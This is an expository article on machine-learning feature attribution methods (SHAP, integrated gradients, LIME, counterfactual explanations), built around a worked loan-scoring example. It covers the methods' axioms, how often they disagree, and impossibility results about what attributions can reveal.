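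Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. The −25 from a complete method is a share of a known total, while the −20.4 from a method without completeness is a coefficient in a fitted model. But completeness only fixes the total, and the two complete methods rank income and debt differently.

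Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, f = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ with fixed c₁ and c₂, then its attributions are the same weighted sum of the attributions for f₁ and f₂. The loan score is a sum of separate parts, so a quick way to check its Shapley values is to attribute each part separately and add the results. The points for years in the job give −8 to job, and the points for income alone give −15 to income. The 20-point joint bonus is lost as soon as either income or debt changes, so each gets half of the loss, or −10. The totals are −8 for job, −25 for income and −10 for debt.

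Both complete methods also have a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy completeness (which they call local accuracy) and two other conditions. These are that a missing feature gets zero, and that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients are the only method based on a single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Their theorem doesn't cover Shapley values, which average over many paths.

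Neither theorem shows that one method is better than the other. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, changing them from (0, 0) to (1, 3) raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole increase to the first input, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

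### Choices that change the result

The loan model produces a score and a decision, and their attributions differ. For the decision, a granted loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Only the reference customer's own application and the version with just the applicant's job history swapped in are granted, so the Shapley values are 0 for job, −0.5 for income and −0.5 for debt. Job gets 0 because it never changes the decision, and income no longer outweighs debt. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore requires all methods in a comparison to explain the same output.

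**The baseline.** The next table keeps the score as the output and calculates Shapley values against three different people.

| Baseline | Score | Job | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference customer: 5 years, $45,000 income, $8,000 debt | 75 | −8 | −25 | −10 |
| New employee, granted: 0 years, $52,000 income, $4,000 debt | 65 | +2 | −25 | −10 |
| Another refused applicant: 5 years, $45,000 income, $12,000 debt | 55 | −8 | −15 | 0 |

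The applicant's single year in the job counts against them when they are compared with the reference customer, but in their favour when they are compared with the new employee. Debt gets an attribution of zero when the baseline is someone who also owes too much. All three rows are correct for their own baselines, so whoever produces the explanation can choose a baseline that suits them. If the background data consisted of the first two people, SHAP would average their rows and give job an attribution of −3.

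Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that represents the absence of any signal and for which the model's output is near zero. Their black image meets both conditions, but a loan application has no equivalent, because an income of zero is informative.

**Attributions can depend on how features are grouped.** Suppose the lender recorded car loans and card debt separately. The applicant owes $9,000 on a car and $6,000 on cards, while the reference customer owes $5,000 and $3,000. Either of the applicant's debts would push the reference customer's total above $10,000, so income, car loan and card debt share the 20-point bonus equally, at 6.7 points each. Income's attribution changes from −25 to −21.7, and the two debts together get −13.3 instead of −10, even though the applicant and the scoring rules are the same.

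Grouping also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Switching patches of the picture on and off cannot explain this, because the label depends on the colour of the whole picture.

**Correlated features.** Replacing features independently can create implausible inputs, such as a high income with an employment history that nobody at that income has. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such inputs distort attributions when they differ greatly from the training data. The alternative is to fill in the missing features with values that are realistic given the known ones. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP does this, but their practical methods often assume that features are independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

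Realistic replacement, however, can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model never uses. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants rent their homes. The model ignores this, but renters in the data tend to have low incomes. Learning that someone rents then lowers their expected score, so renting can receive a negative attribution. Independent replacement would give it exactly zero, which makes it the safer choice for checking whether the model uses a feature.

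**Sample size and computing time.** Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every combination of features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Three features have 8 combinations and 20 have more than a million. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, replacing the pixels one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model, compared with a few hundred at most for integrated gradients. LIME's running time depends mainly on the number of altered copies and the speed of the model. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds. Explaining a large network's classification of one image took about 10 minutes.

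For larger problems, software usually estimates attributions from a sample, so a second run can give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this uncertainty in LIME's results is too important to overlook. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* describes how the SHAP library can select 100 random rows from a larger background dataset without notifying the user or fixing a seed to make the selection repeatable.

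### Eight methods as local approximations

The methods look very different, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight of them do the same kind of thing. Each one fits a linear model g to the original model f in some neighbourhood of the case. In their framework, the explanation is the g that minimises the average of

ℓ(f, g, x, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z

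Here ξ is a random perturbation of the input x, drawn from the distribution Z, which defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f on the perturbed input. A method makes g match either the model's outputs or its gradients.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise added to the case, shrinking towards zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad (an average of gradients at noisy copies) | Random noise added to the case | Gradients |
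| C-LIME (LIME for continuous features) | Random noise added to the case | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Case multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Case multiplied by a random number just below 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Random features switched off, with more weight on closer copies | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
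| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Changes in output |

The framework covers many methods but not some popular ones, including Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps for image classifiers, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a network.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. It concerns a model f and a set G of allowed explanations, such as all linear models. Each explanation in G has a largest loss across all inputs. The smallest of these worst losses is d(f, G), the distance between the model and the best available explanation. The theorem is that however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G). The proof takes the input where the explanation is most wrong and draws a straight line to it from the case being explained. The points on that line form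 this other neighbourhood.

In the loan example, the linear model behind the Shapley values starts at 75 and subtracts 8, 25 and 10 points when job, income and debt, respectively, take the applicant's values. It is exact for both real people but wrong by 10 points on four of the mixed applications. Starting at 70 instead would reduce the largest error to 5 points, the smallest possible for any linear model across all eight combinations, but would make the model wrong about both real people.

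The theorem means that no explanation is best until someone specifies a neighbourhood. It doesn't show that attributions are usually poor, since the bad neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody cares about. If the original model is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem places no limit on the explanation.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the original model whenever that model is simple enough. With continuous features and a linear model, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the weights. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For continuous features, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient × input. For binary features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.

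The advice for continuous data is to report the weights, which show how sensitive the output is to each feature. An applicant who asks why their score is lower than another customer's needs each weight multiplied by the difference between the two customers' values for that feature, not the weight alone.

Their experiments show the same dependence on the question. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and explained 100 of its predictions. To test each explanation, they altered the features it ranked lowest and measured how little the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark can therefore favour one group of attribution methods because of how it alters inputs.

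### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They considered results to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

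The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

- On the COMPAS data, with seven features and a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features.
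- For a classifier of news articles, they compared the top 11 words. Most pairs gave the same word the same position less than 10% of the time.
- For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had an average rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

The image results suggest that grouping matters, but they don't isolate its effect, because different methods were used for patches and pixels. The results for tables fit Han and colleagues' theory better. The gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did integrated gradients and gradient × input, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed.

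To find out how people handle disagreement between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was shown and gradient × input 7.0%. Common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent, that its explanation matched their intuition, or that LIME and SHAP were the usual methods for tabular data. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

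The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. It comes from the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using their favourite method, five had no solution, and two proposed measuring fidelity. This is good evidence that the field lacked an accepted procedure, but the sample is too small to give a reliable percentage.

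Newer measurements show that disagreement varies with the methods and the measure. On credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. They ranked those eight in only moderately similar orders (Kendall's tau = 0.43), and the correlation was not statistically significant with so few features. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature, outright home ownership, eleventh. A lender who reported the top ten features would give similar lists with either method, but one who reported only the main reason would give a different answer depending on the method. Closely related methods can agree much better. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between the signal channels that DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP ranked as important, although it compared them on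 only one event.

Attributions can differ even when only one method is used. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and got different attributions. This can happen because SHAP also depends on the models' outputs for mixed inputs, and models that agree on real cases may disagree on these.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and still both be unfaithful to the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) raises a more basic problem, arguing that common local explanations are uninformative without assumptions about how simple or robust the model is.

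*XALIGN* (2026) instead treats disagreement between methods as a source of insight into the model. This works in the loan example once every method uses the same output, baseline and features. Replacing only the applicant's debt with the reference customer's leaves the score unchanged, while giving the reference customer the applicant's debt lowers the score by 20 points. Both results are correct, and comparing them shows that low debt raises the score only for people with a high enough income, which no single list of three attributions can express.

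## What feature attributions reveal about a model's behaviour

Even a correctly calculated attribution can mislead people who use it to infer how the model would behave on other inputs, as people usually do. A refused applicant who sees −25 points beside income may wrongly conclude that a higher income would raise the score. A developer who sees a bright patch over a watermark may wrongly conclude that the network would answer differently if the watermark were removed.

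### A correct attribution and a wrong conclusion

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let f(x) = x² − x, and explain its output at x = 1, which is 0. Let the baseline be two records, x = √0.6 and x = −√0.6, or about 0.775 and −0.775. The outputs for these records are about −0.175 and 1.375, and their average is 0.6. Because there is only one feature, completeness allows only one attribution:

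f(1) − average baseline output = 0 − 0.6 = −0.6

The slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. A reader could still take the attribution to mean that x pushes the output down, and wrongly expect a higher x to push it down further.

Distrusting the sign would not help the reader. The model g(x) = 0.6 − 0.6x also outputs 0 at x = 1 and averages 0.6 over the two baseline records, so its attribution is −0.6 too. Raising x lowers the output of g but raises the output of f, and someone who sees only the output and the attribution cannot tell which model produced them.

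A feature can also matter to a prediction when its attribution is zero. At x ≈ 1.42, f gives 0.6, the same as the baseline average, so x gets an attribution of zero even though the slope there is about 1.84. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples with more features, including continuous models, in which a feature that matters to the prediction has a SHAP value of exactly zero.

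### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a small increase in x would raise the output. The user sees the attribution and answers by any rule they like, including one that involves chance. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

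- sensitivity is the lowest probability that the user answers "yes", across all the models for which "yes" is right;
- specificity is the lowest probability that the user answers "no", across all the models for which "no" is right.

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem is that no rule can do better than this:

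specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It needs two assumptions. The first is that, for any behaviour near the case, the set of possible models includes some that share this behaviour but differ elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The second is that the question concerns a small region around the case and that some of the baseline lies outside that region.

The proof starts with one model for which the answer is "yes" and another for which it is "no". It keeps both models the same near the case, so that the right answers don't change, and alters their outputs further away, where the baseline records are, until both models have the same attribution. With several features, each model can be a sum of parts that each depend on one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients then give each feature the output of its own part minus that part's average over the baseline, so each attribution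 can be adjusted separately. The user sees the same attribution for both models and so answers "yes" to both with the same probability, p. Sensitivity therefore can't exceed p, and specificity can't exceed 1 − p. The models f and g above are one such pair.

The result applies to several uses of attributions, including finding misleading cues and advising someone how to get a different decision. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which are not complete.

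### Experiments and direct queries

The theorem proves that attributions can fail this badly, but not that they usually do. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks and used attributions to answer questions about their behaviour. SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some questions about behaviour close to the case, which makes sense because these methods describe the model in that region without using a distant baseline.

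Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to run the model on altered inputs and look at the outputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether any value of a feature within a range of width δ would raise the output. Let ε be the largest rise in that range, and let L be the most that the output can change per unit of the feature. The output is then above its present level at every point less than ε/L from the peak, a stretch of width 2ε/L. A query at a random point in the range lands there with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so with n queries

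sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

There are no false alarms, because any query that finds a higher output shows that one exists. With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

The formula assumes that the whole stretch lies inside the range. If the peak is at the edge, half of the stretch can fall outside, which halves the chance of success. The number of features matters much more. If ten features can change together, a query has to land in the right 40% of the range for all ten, so the chance of success is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001.

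| Features changed together | Position of the peak | Queries | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inside the range | 5 | 92% |
| 1 | At the edge | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | Inside the range | 20,000 | 88% |
| 10 | In a corner | 20,000 | 0.2% |

Direct querying can answer questions about one feature with few queries, but questions about many features can require impractically many. Testing ten features one at a time takes only about 50 queries, but it misses any rise in the model's output that requires several features to change together.

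The loan score has jumps, so no value of L exists for it, but eight queries are enough to answer the refused applicant's question about income. Raising the income in steps of $1,000 leaves the score at 32 until the income reaches $40,000, when the score rises to 47. The Shapley value of −25 does not show the threshold, the size of this gain, or that the applicant would still be refused even with a score of 47.

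### Replies to the theorem

One objection is that the theorem's sensitivity and specificity describe the worst model in a rich class, which may be very different from a trained network. The experiments weaken this objection because their networks were trained in the ordinary way. But the experiments also show that performance depends on the method and the question, which a worst-case theorem can't capture.

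Users can also get around the theorem if they know that the model is simple. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the case and the baseline, so dividing by that difference recovers the weight. In the loan model, this works for years in the job, at least up to five years. The applicant has four years fewer than the reference customer and an attribution of −8 points, which gives the correct 2 points per year. For income, the same calculation divides −25 points by −$13,000 and gives about 1.9 points for each extra $1,000, but the first extra $1,000 actually adds nothing. Users therefore have to know in advance which features the calculation is valid for.

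*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* examines how simple a model has to be for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's output alone had left open. SHAP values are informative about decision trees if the recipient knows a limit on the trees' depth, but not if the depth is unlimited. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but informative if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change. So gradients need an assumption of their own, even though Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because in a rich class of models any finite set of explanations is compatible with any predictions elsewhere.

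This standard is demanding because the recipient must be able to exclude something with certainty. A developer looking for a bug can act on a hint and check it, and the paper accepts that explanations are useful for debugging and data exploration. Its positive results are modest. SHAP passes for trees with a depth limit of 30, which can have about a billion endpoints, but passing means only that the values exclude something. The paper proposes sending the recipient a guarantee about the model's simplicity or stability along with the explanation.

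Guarantees about what feature attributions reveal are easiest to give where people least need an explanation. Jessica (2023) makes this point in *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, her account of a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg. When a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, SHAP provably recovers those curves, but people can already inspect them. In a deep network with many interacting features, each SHAP value averages over a huge number of feature combinations.

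Another reply is that attributions are correct answers to a different question. The −0.6 in the one-feature example is exactly the difference between the output at x = 1 and the average baseline output. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) compares explanations to statistics such as averages. Each summarises a complicated object but can't answer every question about it, so whoever proposes one should state which question it answers. Sarpong and Commey similarly think that asking which of two disagreeing attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods satisfy different axioms. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) distinguishes between asking how a prediction differs from the background data, which is SHAP's question, and asking what produces the change in output between two particular inputs.

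This reply is right, and it also gives users a reason to choose the baseline carefully. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers medical models, for which a black image or a row of zeros may have no clinical meaning. The paper treats the attribution against a true counterfactual, such as the same patient without the disease, as the ideal. It proves that a baseline closer to that counterfactual gives integrated gradients a smaller worst-case error, provided that the model's gradients are bounded and can't change too fast. In a given case, the closer baseline may still give a larger actual error. A better baseline improves the comparison, but the attribution still doesn't predict what happens when a feature changes.

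### Image maps that barely depend on the model

For images, a more basic doubt is whether the attribution describes the model at all. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran sanity checks on attribution methods by scrambling a network's parameters or its training data. According to Aksoy's summary in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), some widely used methods produced maps that did not depend on either. These methods were apparently responding to structure in the picture.

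An attribution method is unsuitable for debugging a model if its maps stay the same when the model's parameters change. Passing this check doesn't establish that a method is suitable, because its maps can change with the parameters and still misrepresent what the network uses.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a more specific test. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped to predict the animal. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, on each version, and then explained the networks' outputs for the same test pictures with and without the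 watermark.

The networks trained on the first version learned the misleading cue. They scored a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92% of the time when the watermark still favoured dogs, but only 79% when it appeared equally on both animals. Networks trained with the useless watermark did so about 89% of the time on every version of the test.

The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever dataset the network was trained on. Across five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, the presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been useful in training explained only 2–3%.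 A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from the network, produced similar maps.

Brightness was part of the reason. When the researchers reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones, the pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well. But GradientSHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network's layers, gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did so in two of the three training conditions. This method multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so when the baseline is all zeros, pixels with higher numbers tend to get larger attributions.

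The comparison between useful and useless watermarks is the strongest part of the experiment. The heatmaps gave the watermark even more importance for networks trained without watermarks, but that isn't necessarily an error. Those networks' score fell from 90% on clean pictures to 85% when watermarks appeared more often on dogs, so the watermark was evidently affecting their outputs. Clark and colleagues tested only one kind of network, used each method's default settings, and did not include LIME. Their results don't prove that every heatmap is useless, but they undermine the common inference that a network uses a highlighted watermark to tell the classes apart. A developer needs other evidence to conclude that.

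### Suppressor variables

A feature can also deserve a large attribution without predicting anything. Suppose a clothed person stands on a scale, and a model estimates their body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes:

estimate = scale reading − weight of clothes

In the baseline data, the average scale reading is 72 kg and the average weight of clothes is 2 kg. For someone with a reading of 75 kg and 5 kg of clothes, the model estimates a body weight of 70 kg, the same as its average estimate. The reading gets an attribution of +3 and the clothes get −3. If heavy and light people dress alike, the weight of someone's clothes alone doesn't help predict their body weight, but the model still has to subtract it from the reading.

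Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it has no association with the target but helps a model remove unwanted variation from another feature. Clark and colleagues explain that a watermark on an image of an animal can act as one, because a network may have to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. They hold that a feature must be associated with the target to count as important, and they criticise attribution methods for assigning importance to features that are not.

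Whether that criticism holds depends on the question the attribution is used to answer. The −3 for clothes accurately describes the model, and a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should see it. It misleads anyone who takes it as evidence that clothes predict body weight, or who removes the feature to "correct" the model. Removing it would leave the model unable to allow for heavy clothes. Clark and colleagues raise the same possibility for race and sex, which a model of reoffending might use only to remove their influence from its other inputs. An auditor who finds a large attribution for race would need further analysis to distinguish this use from discrimination.

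### Choosing the threshold in an evaluation

Researchers often evaluate heatmaps by comparing them with an area that an expert has marked. To do this, they first select only the pixels above some threshold. Aksoy tested how the choice of threshold affects the scores of seven methods, using 500 pictures of skin lesions and a network that classified them as melanoma or not. The score is the area shared by the selected pixels and the lesion, divided by the total area they cover together. The table shows four of the methods.

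| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Summary score over 19 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI (integrated gradients grouped into regions) | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

LIME ranked fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its score stayed the same because its maps consist of whole patches, and all three thresholds selected the same ones. The other methods' selections shrank as the threshold rose. A researcher who reported only one threshold could therefore present LIME as either mediocre or the best.

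Aksoy proposes summarising the scores over the whole range of thresholds, which ranks XRAI first. This avoids choosing an arbitrary threshold, but it still measures overlap with the lesion, not faithfulness. If the network were relying on a ruler beside the lesion, a faithful map would highlight the ruler and score badly. High overlap means the map marks what a doctor would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility.

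### From the model to the world

Even a perfect explanation of a model does not by itself explain the phenomenon it predicts. In *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2023) separates explanations of a model from explanations of the phenomenon, and associations from causes. His example is a model that predicts strokes. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction has a question about the model, namely which features it used. A scientist who wants to discover unknown risk factors and a patient who wants to lower their risk have questions about strokes themselves.

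The patient's question is also causal. Facial drooping is an early symptom of stroke, so a model could use it to predict stroke well, and an attribution could correctly give it a large number. But treating the drooping would not prevent the stroke. Predictive models can use causes of an outcome, its effects, and features that share a cause with it, and as Clark and colleagues note, attribution methods cannot distinguish between these.

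Correlated features complicate attribution even for someone who only wants to know what predicts the outcome. If income and rent rise together, one model may rely mostly on income and an equally accurate one mostly on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, with such features, no method can rank all of them faithfully for each model and also keep the ranking stable across equally good models. The ranking from any single model therefore depends partly on chance during training.

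*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found that tree-based models trained on the same data had perfectly correlated SHAP values, but that SHAP values differed between types of model. A researcher who trained many models, all of them tree-based, could therefore mistake a pattern shared by those models for a fact about the world. Comparing different types of model is a better test, but it still cannot establish causation.

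Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study in *Nature* that used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria clinical trials could relax. A Shapley value is an average, so a criterion's large effects can cancel out, leaving a value near zero that may make the criterion look dispensable. Suppose dropping a limit on blood pressure raises the estimated benefit of a treatment by 10 points if the trial also has an age limit, and lowers it by 10 points if it doesn't. With only these two criteria, the Shapley value for blood pressure is zero, even though dropping the limit changes the estimate in both cases.

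The researchers could detect this by calculating the estimate with and without the blood-pressure limit, under each version of the age rule. That would answer the question about their model, but finding out whether the treatment would help the newly eligible patients requires a clinical trial or a causal analysis of patient records.

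## Telling a person what would change the decision

A refused loan applicant who asks what to change can get a more direct answer from a counterfactual explanation than from an attribution. The counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that the lender would have accepted, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running that application. It can still be poor advice, because under Wachter and colleagues' definition everything it doesn't mention stays the same, and people can rarely change one fact about themselves without affecting others.

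### Searching for the nearest accepted input

Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the input. They look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and the second penalises a large change to the input. In practice, the search solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to the target. It can get stuck at an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

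They recommend this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values for that feature and the feature's median. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

To show how much the distance matters, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score in the law school entrance exam. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. These are the answers for one student:

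| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Student's real values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is useless because nobody has a grade average of 8.4. The search also produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3, until the researchers restricted it to the two values in the data. With that restriction, the counterfactuals for the Black students in their examples changed the student's race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that a prediction is independent of race, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the prediction depends.

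### The refused applicant's options

The applicant in the loan example has been in the job for one year, earns $32,000, owes $15,000 and needs 60 points.

| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | Refused |
| Debt to $10,000 | 32 | Refused |
| Income to $40,000 | 47 | Refused |
| Income to $40,000 and years in job to 5 | 55 | Refused |
| Income to $40,000 and debt to $10,000 | 67 | Granted |

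Reducing the debt alone doesn't change the decision, although debt had a Shapley value of −10. Income had the largest attribution, −25, but raising it is not enough either, even with four more years in the job. The largest attribution therefore doesn't identify a change that would secure the loan. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, make the same point about loan decisions in general, and add that the most important feature may be one nobody can change.

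Here the nearest accepted application is the same however the lender weights the features, because every accepted application has an income of at least $40,000 and a debt of at most $10,000. But a search that follows the gradient from the applicant's own values would miss it, because the gradient is zero for income and debt. The search would raise the years in the job and stop at 40 points. For a model with jumps like this one, it is better to try different values directly.

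Some changes are impossible for a particular person, so most software lets the user hold certain features constant or limit their range. These limits can leave no answer. If the applicant can't earn more, or can't reduce their debt, no other change will raise the score to 60. The lender should then tell them that no change they can make would get them the loan.

### Several answers at once

A single counterfactual may recommend the one change that a person cannot make. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, therefore searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. It minimises

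(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms again reward reaching the desired decision and staying close to the original input, and the third rewards variety. K is a table whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det(K) is its determinant. With two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart.

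DiCE also replaces Wachter and colleagues' squared error with a penalty that falls to zero once the output is safely past the decision threshold. An applicant only needs to be accepted, and pushing the output further would require larger changes than necessary. For categories such as type of employment, the distance is 1 if the value changes and 0 if it doesn't.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about bail, income and credit. It produced much more varied counterfactuals than earlier methods. In place of an experiment with people, they trained a very simple classifier on the counterfactuals alone, to see whether someone could use them to guess the model's other decisions near the case. The classifier approximated the model about as accurately as LIME did. This suggests that a few counterfactuals contain a good deal of information about the model's behaviour near the case,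 but the test didn't show that people can extract it.

More answers help only if there are different ways to be accepted. In the loan example, every way requires both a higher income and lower debt, so DiCE could produce only variations on the same advice. If the lender also gave 30 points for a guarantor, the applicant could reach 62 without changing anything else, and a varied set of answers would be much more likely to include that option.

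### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature's value is necessary for an output if changing that value alone could change the output. It is sufficient if the output would stay the same however the other features changed. For the refused applicant, the income of $32,000 is sufficient for refusal because it limits the score to 40, and the debt of $15,000 is sufficient because it limits the score to 55. Neither is necessary, because if only one changed, the other would still cause refusal.

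For someone with five years in the job, an income of $45,000 and a debt of $12,000, however, the debt is both necessary and sufficient for the refusal. Paying off $2,000 would raise the score from 55 to 75, and no change to the other features would get them the loan.

Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, turn these definitions into measurements. They ask a counterfactual method for a certain number of different counterfactuals under various restrictions, and calculate

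necessity = share found when only this feature may change

sufficiency = share found when every feature may change − share found when this feature stays fixed

The applicant's income has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 − 0 = 1.

The researchers applied the measures to the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, using 200 test cases from each of three datasets.

- On German credit data with 20 features, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced a counterfactual almost every time.
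- On the same data and on a dataset about incomes, the sufficiency of the top features was close to 0.
- On data from the company LendingClub, one feature dominated, a loan grade that the company itself had assigned. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases, and changing LIME's top feature alone was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual. Even so, the measured sufficiency was below 20% when the researchers used DiCE.

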